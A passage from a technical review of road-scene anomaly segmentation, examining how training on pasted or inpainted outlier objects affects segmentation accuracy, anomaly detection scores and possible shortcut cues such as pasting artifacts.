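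Liu and colleagues freeze the existing network and add a module beside it. The module uses the backbone's features to compute a correction, which is added to the features that enter the final segmentation layers. The logits computed without the correction give the class labels, and those computed with it give the free energy. The module is trained to reproduce the original network's labels and entropy on known pixels and to raise the energy on pasted pixels. Because the labels come from the uncorrected logits, known-class accuracy can't change unless the anomaly map overrides them. The module adds 30.9 million parameters. When the group instead trained it as an independent detector, without passing its correction through the frozen final layers, AP on the Lost & Found validation set dropped from 56.9% to 32.6%.

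Several studies report mIoU before and after training with outliers. The figures in the table come from Cityscapes, except those from Grcić and colleagues, which come from StreetHazards, a simulated driving dataset.

| Study | Part trained | Network | mIoU before | mIoU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Whole network | DeepLabv3+ | 90% | 89% |
| Chan and colleagues | Whole network | DualGCN | 80% | 76% |
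| Grcić and colleagues | Whole network and new head | LDN-121 | 65.0% | 63.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Final classification layer | DeepLabv3+, larger backbone | 90.62% | 90.39% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Final classification layer | DeepLabv3+, smaller backbone | 80.50% | 80.50% |
| Nayal and colleagues | 0.21% of the parameters | Mask2Former | 82.25% | 82.20% |

PEBAL does not fit the pattern in the table, which suggests that training less of the network preserves more accuracy. Tian and colleagues report a drop of 0.2 to 0.7 points from tuning only the last block. On the Cityscapes test set, Liu's group measured a drop of 1.27 points for PEBAL, against 0.95 for Chan's retraining of the whole network. Yuyuan Liu was joint first author of both this paper and the PEBAL paper, so the measurement is unlikely to be biased against PEBAL. When Nayal's group trained Mask2Former with the PEBAL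 loss, mIoU fell from 82.25% to 75.32%, and with the DenseHybrid loss it fell to 80.27%. Those losses were designed for other networks and might have done better with more tuning. Still, the loss function's effect on the logits seems to matter at least as much as the number of weights it can change.

The StreetHazards results that Grcić and colleagues list for other methods are consistent with this. mIoU fell from 65.0% to 61.7% with training that evened out the class probabilities, and to 63.3% with an energy loss. With a separate known/unknown head, which need not change the class logits, mIoU was 66.6%.

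The values around 90% need some caution. According to Tian and colleagues, that version of DeepLabv3+ was trained with different cities held out for validation than in the standard Cityscapes split. It was therefore presumably trained on the standard validation images. A version trained on the standard split, with a somewhat different recipe, scored 81.8%. A drop of one point from 90% may partly reflect the network forgetting images it had memorised. Liu's measurements on the test set avoid this problem.

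All these mIoU figures are also computed without the anomaly map. A pixel flagged as unknown loses its class label, so every false alarm removes a correct label. Grcić and colleagues measure this effect with open-mIoU. They set the threshold to catch 95% of outlier pixels, relabel all flagged pixels as "unknown" and then compute mIoU over the known classes. On StreetHazards, DenseHybrid falls from 63.0% to 45.8%, and the original network, with its largest logit as the score, falls from 65.0% to 41.2%. Outlier training lowers mIoU by two points, while imperfect anomaly detection lowers it by 17 to 24 points, so the trained network has the higher open-mIoU.

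A less demanding threshold reduces mIoU much less. Chan and colleagues found that flagging pixels above 30% of the maximum entropy changed the mIoU of their retrained DeepLabv3+ by less than a point. A 20% threshold lowered it by three points, compared with five for the network before outlier training.

### What the losses cannot tell apart

The outlier losses depend only on the network's outputs and the mask of unknown pixels, which are exactly the pasted ones. A network that responds to unfamiliar objects and one that responds to hard edges and COCO's colours therefore have the same loss if both produce logits of 2, 2, 2 on a pasted sofa and 8, 0, 0 on the road around it.

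The loss on known pixels doesn't penalize a network for detecting pasting, because none of those pixels were pasted. Gradient descent strengthens whatever features reduce the loss, and a trace that accompanies every pasted object may be easier to learn than the many shapes of sofas, clocks and suitcases. The trace doesn't have to be present at each pixel, since a deep network combines information from a wide area and an edge can raise the score well inside the object. Zhang and colleagues align the styles of COCO and Cityscapes because they regard the difference between them as an obvious shortcut of this kind.

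A network can learn the shortcut more easily when all its weights are retrained, because it can develop new features for edges or camera noise. If the backbone is frozen, the last layers can only recombine features it already learned for recognising streets. Those features may still carry enough colour and texture to identify pixels from another photograph, so freezing the backbone probably reduces the problem without removing it.

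One loss does work against part of the shortcut, although Liu and colleagues introduced it for another purpose: to make their module reliable in unfamiliar surroundings. It is a contrastive loss on the module's internal features r. For a pixel i and another pixel j of the same kind, known or outlier, it is

−log [exp(r_i · r_j / τ) / (exp(r_i · r_j / τ) + Σ_n exp(r_i · r_n / τ))]

where n runs over pixels of the opposite kind and τ is a constant, set to 0.1. The loss falls when pixels of the same kind have similar features and pixels of opposite kinds have dissimilar ones. The comparison pixels come from pasted street images and also from whole COCO photographs, in which the objects have no pasted edges. As the paper defines its masks, the background of a COCO photograph belongs to the same group as the road, so COCO's colours alone wouldn't separate the groups either. The energy loss that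 trains the module alongside it, however, still uses pasted objects only.

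## How much does pasting improve detection of real unknown objects?

To measure how much pasting helps, we need to test the same network before and after training on pasted objects. Scores from different papers aren't a fair comparison, because the detectors also differ in their networks and losses. De Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation* on Mask2Anomaly, RbA and RPL, the module that Liu and colleagues attach to a frozen network. They used each method's original code and default settings and changed only the training images. They were mainly interested in inpainting and used pasted COCO objects as the baseline, so they had little reason to exaggerate the benefit of pasting.

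| Test set | Method | AP without pasting | AP with pasting | FPR95 without | FPR95 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | Mask2Anomaly | 36.8% | 64.5% | 13.9% | 13.1% |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | RPL | 1.6% | 58.4% | 66.3% | 3.2% |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | RbA | 61.0% | 70.9% | 10.6% | 8.7% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | Mask2Anomaly | 93.0% | 94.7% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
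| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | RPL | 53.0% | 78.3% | 39.6% | 18.1% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | RbA | 86.9% | 91.1% | 86.4% | 5.4% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | Mask2Anomaly | 73.6% | 94.8% | 6.9% | 0.4% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | RPL | 45.2% | 94.3% | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | RbA | 95.9% | 98.2% | 0.2% | 0.04% |

AP rose in every row. On Road Anomaly, the set of 60 web photographs, it also rose from 55.7% to 78.9% for Mask2Anomaly, from 15.0% to 59.2% for RPL and from 78.4% to 83.4% for RbA. The smallest gains were 1.7 points for Mask2Anomaly on the anomaly track and 2.3 points for RbA on the obstacle track.

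The SegmentMeIfYouCan values probably come from the public validation images. There are only 10 for the anomaly track and 30 for the obstacle track, so a single difficult photograph could move the values by several points. *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond* (Galesso, Schröppel and colleagues, 2024) lists results for RbA with and without outliers on the larger hidden test sets, where the outliers add 8.4 points on the anomaly track and 7.2 on the obstacle track. Pasting seems to help RbA more than the small validation sets suggest.

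On Lost & Found, Mask2Anomaly's AP rises by 28 points while its FPR95 hardly changes. AP improves when most outlier pixels receive higher anomaly scores than known pixels, but FPR95 stays high if the hardest 5% of them still look like road or hedge. In an average frame, that 5% is about 240 pixels, which could be the edges of several objects or one small object that the network misses entirely. At an FPR95 of 13.1%, the detector still flags more than 220,000 known pixels per frame.

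RPL's gain of 57 points is partly due to its very low starting AP of 1.6%, which is below even the 4.6% that Tian and colleagues list for the plain softmax threshold on these images. Tian and colleagues' before-and-after figures are probably a better guide to what pasting does for a conventional network, because they score pixels by free energy both times. Slight blurring of their final score map may account for a little of the gain.

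| Network and test set | AP before | AP after | FPR95 before | FPR95 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger backbone, Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 16.1% | 58.8% | 41.8% | 4.8% |
| Smaller backbone, Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 25.8% | 59.8% | 32.3% | 6.5% |
| Larger backbone, Road Anomaly | 19.5% | 45.1% | 70.2% | 44.6% |
| Smaller backbone, Road Anomaly | 24.4% | 62.4% | 63.4% | 28.3% |

Both papers measured these Lost & Found gains on the 100 validation images, and Tian's group also used those images to choose which saved version of the network to report. Their method, PEBAL, had an AP of 44.2% on the hidden test images, almost 15 points lower than on the validation images. Neither paper compared its results with a network that received the same extra training on unaltered street images. Extra training alone is unlikely to produce a gain of 30 or 40 points, but it could explain a gain of one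 or two points.

### Why the gains differ

Pasting raises AP most for networks that start with a low AP, which brings the methods closer together. On Lost & Found, AP for the three methods in de Jorge's comparison ranges from 1.6% to 61.0% without pasting and from 58.4% to 70.9% with it. On the obstacle track, the gap between the highest and lowest AP shrinks from 51 points to 4. Mask2Anomaly and RbA start higher because they classify whole regions instead of single pixels, which removes much of the pixel-level noise from the score.

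A network with a higher mIoU on known classes can still be worse at detecting unknown objects. Of Tian's two networks, the one with the larger backbone has the higher mIoU, but its free energy was the worse anomaly score before outlier training and remained well behind on Road Anomaly afterwards.

How much detection can improve also depends on which area the benchmark scores. Tian and colleagues also tested the larger network on the original Lost and Found test set, which scores only the drivable area. Without outlier training, free energy reached 66.4% AP on this set, compared with 16.1% on the Fishyscapes version, which also scores buildings, trees and sky. Training with outliers raised AP to 78.3%, a much smaller gain. It also cut FPR95 from 15.7% to 0.8%, which may be the more useful improvement for a vehicle.

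Object size affects the gain from pasting mainly because it affects how well the network detects outliers beforehand. In Lost & Found and on the obstacle track, outliers make up about 0.3% of the scored pixels, and pasting raised Mask2Anomaly's AP by 28 and 21 points. On the anomaly track they make up 14.4%, and the network's AP was already 93.0% before training with pasted objects. Size doesn't fully explain the starting AP, since Mask2Anomaly started at only 55.7% on Road Anomaly, which also has many large objects.

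Pasting doesn't address the drop in detection in scenes that look unlike Cityscapes. De Jorge and colleagues inserted the same 25 types of object into street images from Cityscapes, from IDD, which was recorded in India, and from ACDC, which covers fog, night, rain and snow. After training with pasted COCO objects, Mask2Anomaly reached an AP of 93.9% in the Cityscapes scenes, 85.5% in IDD and 72.8% in ACDC. RPL also fell, from 88.4% to 78.7% and 65.4%. The inserted objects are synthetic, but because their types stay the same, the scenes account for most of the difference.

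The anomaly scores explain the drop. Unknown objects scored high in every dataset, but pixels of known classes also scored higher when the scene was unfamiliar. In one ACDC image, Mask2Anomaly gave the night sky a particularly high score. Pasting COCO objects into Cityscapes photographs adds many new objects but no new skies, so it doesn't train the network to treat a black sky as normal. De Jorge and colleagues argue that anomaly detection tests should avoid such shifts because vehicles will operate in areas that their training data represent well, but that is a strong assumption for a car that has to drive at night.

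A detector trained with pasted objects can also perform poorly. Zheng and colleagues list an AP of 10.5% for PEBAL on the obstacle track, compared with 43.4% for the softmax threshold, although the two results may come from different networks. PEBAL's margin losses are one possible cause, since Liu's group found that they did much worse than a simpler loss on this track's validation images.

### Detectors that train without outliers

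In *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes*, Di Biase and colleagues warned that training on outlier samples could weaken a detector's ability to generalise to all possible anomalies. Their detector, SynBoost, redraws the street image from the predicted labels and looks for places where the result differs from the original. It uses no pasted objects, but it does learn from the void regions of Cityscapes. On the hidden Lost & Found images, it reached an AP of 43.2%, within one percentage point of PEBAL, but its FPR95 was 15.8%, about twice PEBAL's 7.6%.

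Galesso and colleagues use no outliers at all. Their method, DOoD, works on the features inside a segmentation network that has learned only the known classes. Each feature is a list of numbers describing one small square of the image. They add random noise ε to the features of ordinary Cityscapes images and train a small diffusion model to predict that noise, which takes about five hours on one graphics card. At test time they add noise to each new feature and compare the direction of the prediction ε̂ with that of the true noise:

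score = −(ε̂ · ε) / (|ε̂| |ε|)

The score is −1 when the two directions agree exactly and rises as they diverge. The model has learned to remove noise only from features of known things, so its predictions should be worse on an unfamiliar object. DOoD computes this score at 25 noise levels and averages the result with the network's free energy.

The diffusion model must process each feature separately. When Galesso's group instead used a common design that also processes the neighbouring features, AP on Road Anomaly fell from 84.7% to 67.3%. The neighbouring features apparently provided enough information about an unfamiliar feature for the model to remove its noise anyway.

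Galesso and colleagues describe DOoD as on par with or better than the state of the art, but their ranking leaves out detectors trained with outliers because, they say, these need additional data. The table includes some of those detectors. EAM is another mask-based method, from Grcić's group. cDNP, an earlier method from Galesso's group, compares features with stored ones from the training images. Each cell gives AP, then FPR95, in per cent.

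| Method | Outliers in training | Road Anomaly | Anomaly track | Fishyscapes Lost & Found | Obstacle track |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | No | 78.5 / 11.8 | 86.1 / 15.9 | 61.0 / 10.6 | 87.9 / 3.3 |
| RbA | Yes | 85.4 / 6.9 | 94.5 / 4.6 | 70.8 / 6.3 | 95.1 / 0.1 |
| EAM | Yes | 69.4 / 7.7 | 93.8 / 4.1 | 81.5 / 4.2 | 92.9 / 0.5 |
| cDNP | No | 85.6 / 9.8 | 88.9 / 11.4 | 66.2 / 27.8 | 72.7 / 1.4 |
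| DOoD, Segmenter features | No | 89.1 / 8.8 | 90.8 / 8.4 | 43.0 / 30.2 | – |
| DOoD, SETR features | No | 88.6 / 13.1 | – | 64.4 / 27.7 | 64.3 / 2.6 |

DOoD has the highest AP here on Road Anomaly and comes within four points of outlier-trained RbA on the anomaly track. It does much worse on small objects. Its FPR95 of 27.7% on Lost & Found means about 470,000 wrongly flagged pixels per frame, compared with 107,000 for RbA with outliers. Galesso and colleagues attribute this to the coarse feature maps, in which a distant box may fill only a fraction of one cell. The weakness may therefore come from low resolution rather than the lack of outliers, which is consistent with RbA reaching 87.9% on the obstacle track without outliers.

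The small objects matter a lot for driving. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) reviews road obstacle detection as a practical application and analyses methods on the obstacle track and on LostAndFound-NoKnown, a version of Lost and Found without hazards from known classes.

Yan and Elger have since narrowed the gap on small objects with a 2026 method that needs neither outlier images nor retraining. They report an AP of 75.0% on Fishyscapes Lost & Found when they prompt CLIP, an image-and-text model, for out-of-distribution objects, and 92.8% on the anomaly track with an FPR95 of 2.9%. The Fishyscapes result is the highest in their own comparison and higher than RbA's 70.8% with pasted objects, but lower than EAM's 81.5%. However, CLIP was trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures, so "no outliers" means only that nobody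 labelled any for this task.

### The leading methods in 2025 and 2026

Some of the strongest recent detectors still use pasted COCO objects. Zheng and colleagues (2025) start from RbA's anomaly score and add SAM, a large general-purpose model that outlines objects. RbA often finds only part of an object, such as one side of a damaged tyre, and raises false alarms well away from the road. The added components use SAM's features to complete the object and a map of the road surface to suppress the false alarms. They raise AP from 85.4% to 92.5% on Road Anomaly and from 70.8% to 76.1% on Lost & Found. Pasting improved RbA by 7 and 10 points on these sets, so the added components gain about as much as pasting did on Road Anomaly and about half as much on Lost & Found.

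Pasted objects still improve detection when SAM is used. Just passing RbA's score map to SAM as a prompt gave an AP of 85.9% on Road Anomaly and 70.5% on Lost & Found, about the same as without SAM. Training SAM's final part on pasted images raised these to 92.3% and 73.0%.

*Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) ranks OoDDINO first on Road Anomaly with an AP of 95.2%, followed by RbA with 90.3% and DOoD with 89.1%. The ranking omits Zheng's method, which would come second. It marks some methods as training-free, but this doesn't show which of them use outliers. It also marks PEBAL as training-free, although Tian and colleagues trained its last block on pasted objects.

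A high rank on these 60 photographs is also weak evidence that a method will do well on other scenes. JSRNet, which models the road surface and uses no external outliers, has an AP of 94.4% on Road Anomaly in Galesso's table, but 33.6% on the anomaly track and 28.1% on the obstacle track.

Published baselines vary so much that some reported improvements are hard to believe. For Mask2Anomaly with pasted outliers on Lost & Found, Galesso's group lists an AP of 46.0%, de Jorge's group 64.5% and Zheng's group 69.4%. They may have used different trained copies of the model, or someone may have mixed up validation and test results. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports that its method, VL-Anomaly, which builds on Mask2Anomaly, raises AP from 46.0% to 69.5% on the validation images, but the gain would be only 0.1 points if measured against Zheng's figure.

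Even methods with the best pixel scores detect many objects poorly. Zheng's method has an AP of 98.3% on the obstacle track, but its component-wise F1 score, which counts missed objects and false detections instead of pixels, is only 69.6%. RbA's F1 score on the same measure is 60.1%, and PEBAL's is 5.5%.

### Overlap between COCO and the test objects

The benchmarks count a sheep as unknown because it belongs to no Cityscapes class, even if the network has seen hundreds of sheep pasted into its training images. Such overlap is possible with Road Anomaly, which contains animals. COCO's 80 object classes include ten animals, among them sheep, cows, horses and dogs, and removing only the Cityscapes classes leaves all ten in the training set.

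Tian and colleagues say they also removed images showing objects that appear in their test sets. But they describe one experiment as using all 80 COCO classes, which would bring back the animals as well as cars and people. The two descriptions can't both be literally true of the same selection.

The overlap can explain very little of the improvement on Lost & Found. Free energy without outliers gave an AP of 16.1%, and Tian's group raised this to 53.6% with a single randomly chosen COCO class. This increase is about nine tenths of the gain from three quarters of the classes, and a class such as clocks has little in common with the hazards in these images.

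Road Anomaly and the anomaly track may be different, because their objects are closer to COCO's. The nearest evidence comes from de Jorge and colleagues, who compared training with two lists of inpainted objects, the COCO classes and 25 types that might turn up in a street, such as wild animals and rubbish bags. On Road Anomaly, the street list gave a higher AP than the COCO list, by four points for Mask2Anomaly and five for RPL. Overlap between the training and test objects could explain the difference.

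Results on their synthetic test images are evidence against a large effect from overlap between training and test object types. These images contain exactly the 25 types on the street list, so training on that list gives complete overlap. It did better than the COCO list for both methods in the ACDC scenes, worse for both in IDD, and better for only one in Cityscapes. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that COCO's greater variety makes up for the poorer match. However, the COCO list also includes animals, so neither list tests what happens without any overlap.

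Leaving out pasted objects doesn't make the test objects entirely new to a network either. De Jorge and colleagues note that the segmentation network Segmenter is first trained on ImageNet-21k, a photograph collection with about 21,000 classes, including many animals. DOoD takes its features from the same kind of network. For both groups of detectors, we can safely say that the test objects were never a known class in the road training. To find out how much the pasted animals contribute, researchers could leave all ten out of training and score the test images with animals separately from the rest.

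## Do trained detectors respond to novelty or to traces of the insertion?

Training on pasted objects raises AP on real unknown objects, but the gain alone doesn't show what the network responds to. Any object in a road image is either real or inserted, and either known or unknown, which gives four combinations.

| | Known class | Unknown object |
|---|---|---|
| Real | The road, cars and people in Cityscapes. Training label: their class | A suitcase on the pavement. Usually void, so training skips it |
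| Inserted | A pasted or inpainted car. Usually absent from training | A pasted sofa. Training label: unknown |

Outlier training normally uses only real objects from known classes and inserted objects from unknown classes, so a detector can reduce its loss by responding to either novelty or insertion. The two can be distinguished only with the other combinations, such as a real suitcase (unknown) and a pasted car (known). A pure novelty detector flags the suitcase and ignores the car, while a pure insertion detector does the reverse.

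In Fishyscapes Static, as in the training images, the unknown objects are inserted and the known objects are original, so a detector that perfectly recognized insertions, and nothing else, would get a perfect score. Test sets with real unknown objects measure whether a detector finds those objects, but not whether it would also flag a pasted car. The inpainted test sets from de Jorge and colleagues are unusual because they include inserted known objects.

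### Cues that could give an insertion away

| Cue | How insertion produces it | Do real unknown objects share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | A hard mask, or a strip of the old background | No |
| Colour and style | The object comes from another camera and another place | No |
| Sharpness | The object lacks the blur that motion or distance gives its surroundings | No |
| Noise and compression | Rescaling and a different file history change the fine grain | No |
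| Lighting and shadows | Light falls from the wrong side, and the object casts no shadow | No |
| Size and orientation | Random scaling and placement | Sometimes |
| Context | A sofa stands where streets have none | Often |

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) criticises the lighting and orientation of the pasted objects in Fishyscapes, and argues that the lighting provides a cue that real anomalies would not. Blum and colleagues processed the objects to match Cityscapes, but did not adapt shadows and lighting because that requires a 3D model of each object. They also describe adding the synthetic fog in Fishyscapes Static to the known pixels. If this leaves the pasted objects clear in a foggy street, the missing fog is also a cue.

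Size and position are unlikely to be the main cues, at least for the better detectors. Chan and colleagues report that objects on their anomaly track range from 122 to 883,319 pixels, with the largest filling more than a third of the frame, and can appear anywhere in it. In Lost & Found, most objects are small and near the centre. A network that relied on one typical size or position would fail on one of these sets, yet RbA trained with pasted objects has a high AP on both.

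Unlike the other cues, context also works on real objects. A real sofa on a road is out of place, so a network that responds to context will often be right. But it would wrongly flag an overturned car as novel, when it is a known object in an odd position, and it could miss an unfamiliar vehicle driving normally in its lane.

### Three rival explanations

A trained network could flag an object because it is novel, but also because it has insertion artifacts, has a clear outline, or resembles the objects pasted in during training. A network that responds to outlines flags any compact, clearly bounded region unless it recognises the region as a known class, because training penalises it for flagging real cars and people.

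| Test object | Novelty | Artifacts | Outlines | Resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real hazard unlike anything pasted | High score | Low | High | Low |
| Real sheep, after training with pasted sheep | High | Low | High | High |
| Inserted car | Low | High | Low | Low |
| Manhole cover or fresh patch of tar | Low | Low | High | Low |

A real network may well combine several of these. Resemblance probably matters least, because Tian and colleagues' network did well with objects from a single COCO class.

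The possibility that detectors respond to outlines is harder to rule out. In one Indian street scene, de Jorge's group found that Mask2Anomaly gave a high score to an unusual off-road car, although cars are a known class. This is consistent with the network flagging anything that stands out and isn't quite familiar, but the unfamiliar scenery may also have raised the score.

### Networks that never trained on inserted objects

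Even without outlier training, some anomaly scores depend on how an object was pasted. The evidence comes from Fishyscapes Web, a third test set from Blum's group. A script collects recent pictures with transparent backgrounds from the internet, and the researchers paste the objects into Cityscapes images. They planned a new version every three months to test whether methods had overfitted to a fixed set of objects.

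Between March and June 2019 the group also improved the pasting. They added motion blur, distance blur and a glow that imitates overexposure, and changed the colour correction. Some results improved and others got worse.

| Method | What the score measures | AP, March | AP, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature density, several layers | How rare the network's internal features are | 78.9% | 41.9% |
| Feature density, one layer | The same, at a single layer | 61.2% | 30.4% |
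| Nearest neighbours | Similarity to stored features from training images | 50.4% | 36.5% |
| Softmax entropy | How evenly the class shares are spread | 23.6% | 23.8% |
| Bayesian DeepLab | Disagreement between randomly thinned copies of the network | 52.1% | 54.7% |
| Void classifier | The share of an extra class trained on void regions | 52.9% | 56.8% |

The method in the top row learns, at several layers of the network, how common each combination of feature values is in ordinary Cityscapes images. It flags a pixel only if its features are rare at all of those layers. Its FPR95 rose from 9.3% to 47.1%. Blum and colleagues conclude that methods based on internal features are sensitive to visual appearance.

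The June objects were also new, so the better pasting may not account for the whole drop. But if those objects had been harder to detect, the other methods' scores should have dropped too, and they stayed about the same or rose. Random guessing would have scored about the same in both months, 2.6% and 2.8%. Pasting the March objects again with the June procedure would have separated the effect of the pasting from the effect of the new objects.

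The comparison suggests that the features of an ordinary segmentation network already contain traces of how an object was inserted, which outlier training could use. It doesn't show that outlier training teaches a network to detect pasting, because none of these methods trained on pasted objects.

The class outputs seem much less affected. Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, used the image generator Stable Diffusion to paint 42 types of unknown object into Cityscapes photographs, and compared how 40 networks trained only on Cityscapes responded. As a control, they also painted in cars. The networks responded to the synthetic cars much as they did to real ones, and quite differently to the unknown objects.

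This control fills the "inserted, known" cell, but only for networks whose training did not reward detecting traces of inpainting. A network trained to mark every inpainted object as unknown might respond to the same cars very differently. As a baseline, the experiment still suggests that if an outlier-trained network flags inpainted cars, poor image quality alone is unlikely to be the reason.

### Training on pieces of ordinary streets

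One reply to the worry about artifacts is that outlier training improves detection on real photographs, which contain no insertions. A network that had learned only to detect insertions would not be expected to improve there, so training must teach it something that carries over to real objects, though not necessarily what foreign objects look like.

Tu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Supervised Likelihood Estimation with Energy Guidance for Anomaly Segmentation in Urban Scenes*, trained a detector called SLEEG without any foreign objects. They cut patches out of Cityscapes images, pasted them at random positions into other Cityscapes images, and labeled them as anomalous. The patches show ordinary street content such as road, cars and buildings. A novelty detector should not flag such content, but this training treats it as unknown when it is inserted. They based the method on the observation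 that a network's uncertainty about the same patch changes with its surroundings.

The procedure has three steps:

1. Crop rectangles from other street images. Ten per image worked best.
2. Find the corner points in each rectangle and keep only the smallest polygon that contains them all, so that the patches vary in shape.
3. After pasting, split the patch pixels into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, with the scores within each group as similar as possible. Label the first group as unknown and ignore the second.

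The last step, called refinement, removes pixels that fit their new surroundings, such as a piece of road pasted onto a road. The segmentation network stays frozen, and only a small added head learns from the patches. The first row of the table gives the free energy of the same network without this head.

| Training outliers | AP, Lost & Found | FPR95, Lost & Found | AP, Road Anomaly | FPR95, Road Anomaly |
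|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 27.0% | 18.9% | 79.9% |
| Void regions of Cityscapes | 47.3% | 19.3% | 21.3% | 69.1% |
| Square patches | 45.7% | 25.4% | 18.2% | 67.9% |
| Square patches, refined | 62.5% | 13.8% | 34.8% | 47.8% |
| Polygons | 61.9% | 13.3% | 35.9% | 44.8% |
| Polygons, refined | 70.9% | 10.9% | 38.1% | 42.6% |

Both test sets show real objects, and AP roughly doubled on each. A gain on real images therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned anything from the foreign objects in its training data. It may have learned to detect regions that don't match their surroundings, or just regions with a distinct outline.

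The table also contains fairly direct evidence of a shortcut. Changing the patches from squares to polygons raised AP by 16 points on Lost & Found and 18 on Road Anomaly, although the patches came from the same kind of image. Tu and colleagues explain that square patches lead the network to learn a useless rule about shape. Straight sides and right angles are perfect cues for a pasted square but of little help in detecting a real tyre. The polygons are smaller than the rectangles they come from, so some of the gain could be due to size.

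The comparison with detectors trained on foreign objects is mixed, judging by the AP values that Tu's group lists for the hidden Fishyscapes test images. GMMSeg, which describes each known class with a set of Gaussian distributions, needs no outliers for training.

| Detector | Inserted in training | AP, pasted objects (Static) | AP, real objects (Lost & Found) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bevandić and colleagues, 2021 | ImageNet boxes | 96.8% | 31.3% |
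| Liu and colleagues | COCO objects | 96.0% | 54.0% |
| Tian and colleagues | COCO objects | 92.4% | 44.2% |
| Grcić and colleagues | ADE20K objects | 72.3% | 43.9% |
| GMMSeg | Nothing | 76.0% | 55.6% |
| Tu and colleagues | Cityscapes patches | 68.9% | 59.7% |

Of these detectors, SLEEG has the highest AP on real objects and the lowest on pasted ones. All the detectors do worse on Lost & Found, partly because its objects are small and rare, but AP drops by 9 points for SLEEG, 20 for GMMSeg and 28 to 65 for those trained on foreign objects. A detector that relied on traces of pasting would show a large drop like the ones in this last group.

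Tu and colleagues argue instead that COCO and ADE20K contain objects similar to the Pascal VOC objects in Fishyscapes Static, so detectors trained with them have already seen something like the test objects. The high AP on Static after training with one COCO class is evidence against this. The similar look of COCO and VOC images may explain more than shared classes do. Both are general photo collections, and an object from either could stand out from Cityscapes by its colours and textures. SLEEG's patches come from Cityscapes itself and offer much less of that cue. Its low score on Static also suggests that pasted edges alone don't help a detector much.

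On the anomaly track, which has large and varied objects, SLEEG's AP of 52.7% is below the 78.0% of Grcić's DenseHybrid and above the 49.1% of Tian's PEBAL. These detectors also use different networks, so the source of the outliers is only one possible reason for the gaps.

Tu's group removed some of that uncertainty by retraining DenseHybrid with their own patches. On the Lost & Found validation images, AP was 60.5% with the refined polygons, compared with the 63.8% that Grcić and colleagues published for foreign objects from ADE20K. That gap is close to the variation between training runs. FPR95, however, was 18.6% with the patches and 6.1% with the foreign objects. Patches of ordinary street thus gave nearly the same AP as foreign objects, but the foreign objects seem to help with the hardest pixels. The published figures come from Grcić's own training runs, so differences in setup may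 also have contributed.

### When the break in the image is the anomaly

In industrial inspection, detecting a pasted patch is useful in itself because the break it creates resembles a scratch or a crack. In *CutPaste*, Li, Sohn and colleagues (2021) trained a network to tell photographs of flawless products from copies in which they had moved a small rectangle to another spot. They then measured how unusual the network's features were for each new photograph.

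They tested this on MVTec, a set of photographs of 15 kinds of products and materials with real defects. They report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen defective item scores higher than a randomly chosen flawless one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Training task | AUC, MVTec defects | AUC, CIFAR-10 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a moved patch | 95.2% | 69.4% |
| Recognise how far the image was rotated | 73.1% | 91.3% |

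Training on moved patches was excellent for finding damaged surfaces but poor for finding a different kind of object on CIFAR-10, where one class of small photographs counted as normal and the other nine as anomalies. Finding a different kind of object is closer to the task on the road. The comparison isn't exact, because a sofa on a road interrupts the surface around it, while the object in a CIFAR-10 picture fills most of the frame and doesn't interrupt anything.

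Li and colleagues also varied how obvious the change was. AUC on MVTec was 71.3% when they covered the rectangle with plain grey, 76.1% with a random colour, and 90.9% with a patch from the same image. They think the easier versions let the network solve the task with a naive rule that didn't work on real defects. Gains from matching the style of pasted objects to the street, as Zhang and colleagues did, would fit this pattern.

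A learned response to pasting can generalize to new content. In a further experiment, the network was trained only on moved patches, but it achieved an AUC of 99% or more at detecting squares, ellipses and hearts filled with other photographs. It had never seen such fillings and didn't need to recognize their content. A detector could score highly on objects pasted into road scenes in the same way.

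### Tests on outlier-trained networks

De Jorge's group comes closest to a direct test. Their inpainted test sets contain 25 types of unknown object and six known ones: car, bus, bicycle, motorcycle, rider and person. They added the known objects to make sure a network wasn't merely separating synthetic objects from real ones. But they report one score for all pixels, without a separate score for the inserted known objects.

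The pooled scores still put some limits on what the networks can be doing. Suppose a pure insertion detector gives every inserted pixel the same high score, whatever the object. Its precision, and so its AP, would equal the share of inserted pixels that belong to unknown objects. If all 31 object types are equally common and equally large, that share is 25/31, or 81%. Mask2Anomaly and RPL, trained on inpainted objects with COCO's class names, reached an AP of 94.7% and 94.3% on the Cityscapes version, so under these assumptions they can't be pure insertion detectors. But the real share may be different. If known objects made up only 5% of the inserted pixels, a pure insertion detector would score 95%.

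The false alarms leave more room for doubt, because either network could be flagging every inserted car and person without exceeding its published false-alarm rate. At the threshold that catches 95% of unknown pixels, both networks wrongly flag 0.4% of known pixels, or about 8,400 per frame. If each frame has one inserted object, and 6 in 31 of these objects are known, there are about 43,000 wrongly flagged pixels for each inserted known object. That equals a square of 208 by 208 pixels, a plausible size for a nearby car.

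The same study also makes it possible to change the insertion method between training and testing. RPL's results look like this:

| Training objects | AP, pasted test objects (Fishyscapes Static) | AP, inpainted test objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 13.8% |
| Pasted from COCO | 89.6% | 88.4% |
| Inpainted, same class names | 95.1% | 94.3% |

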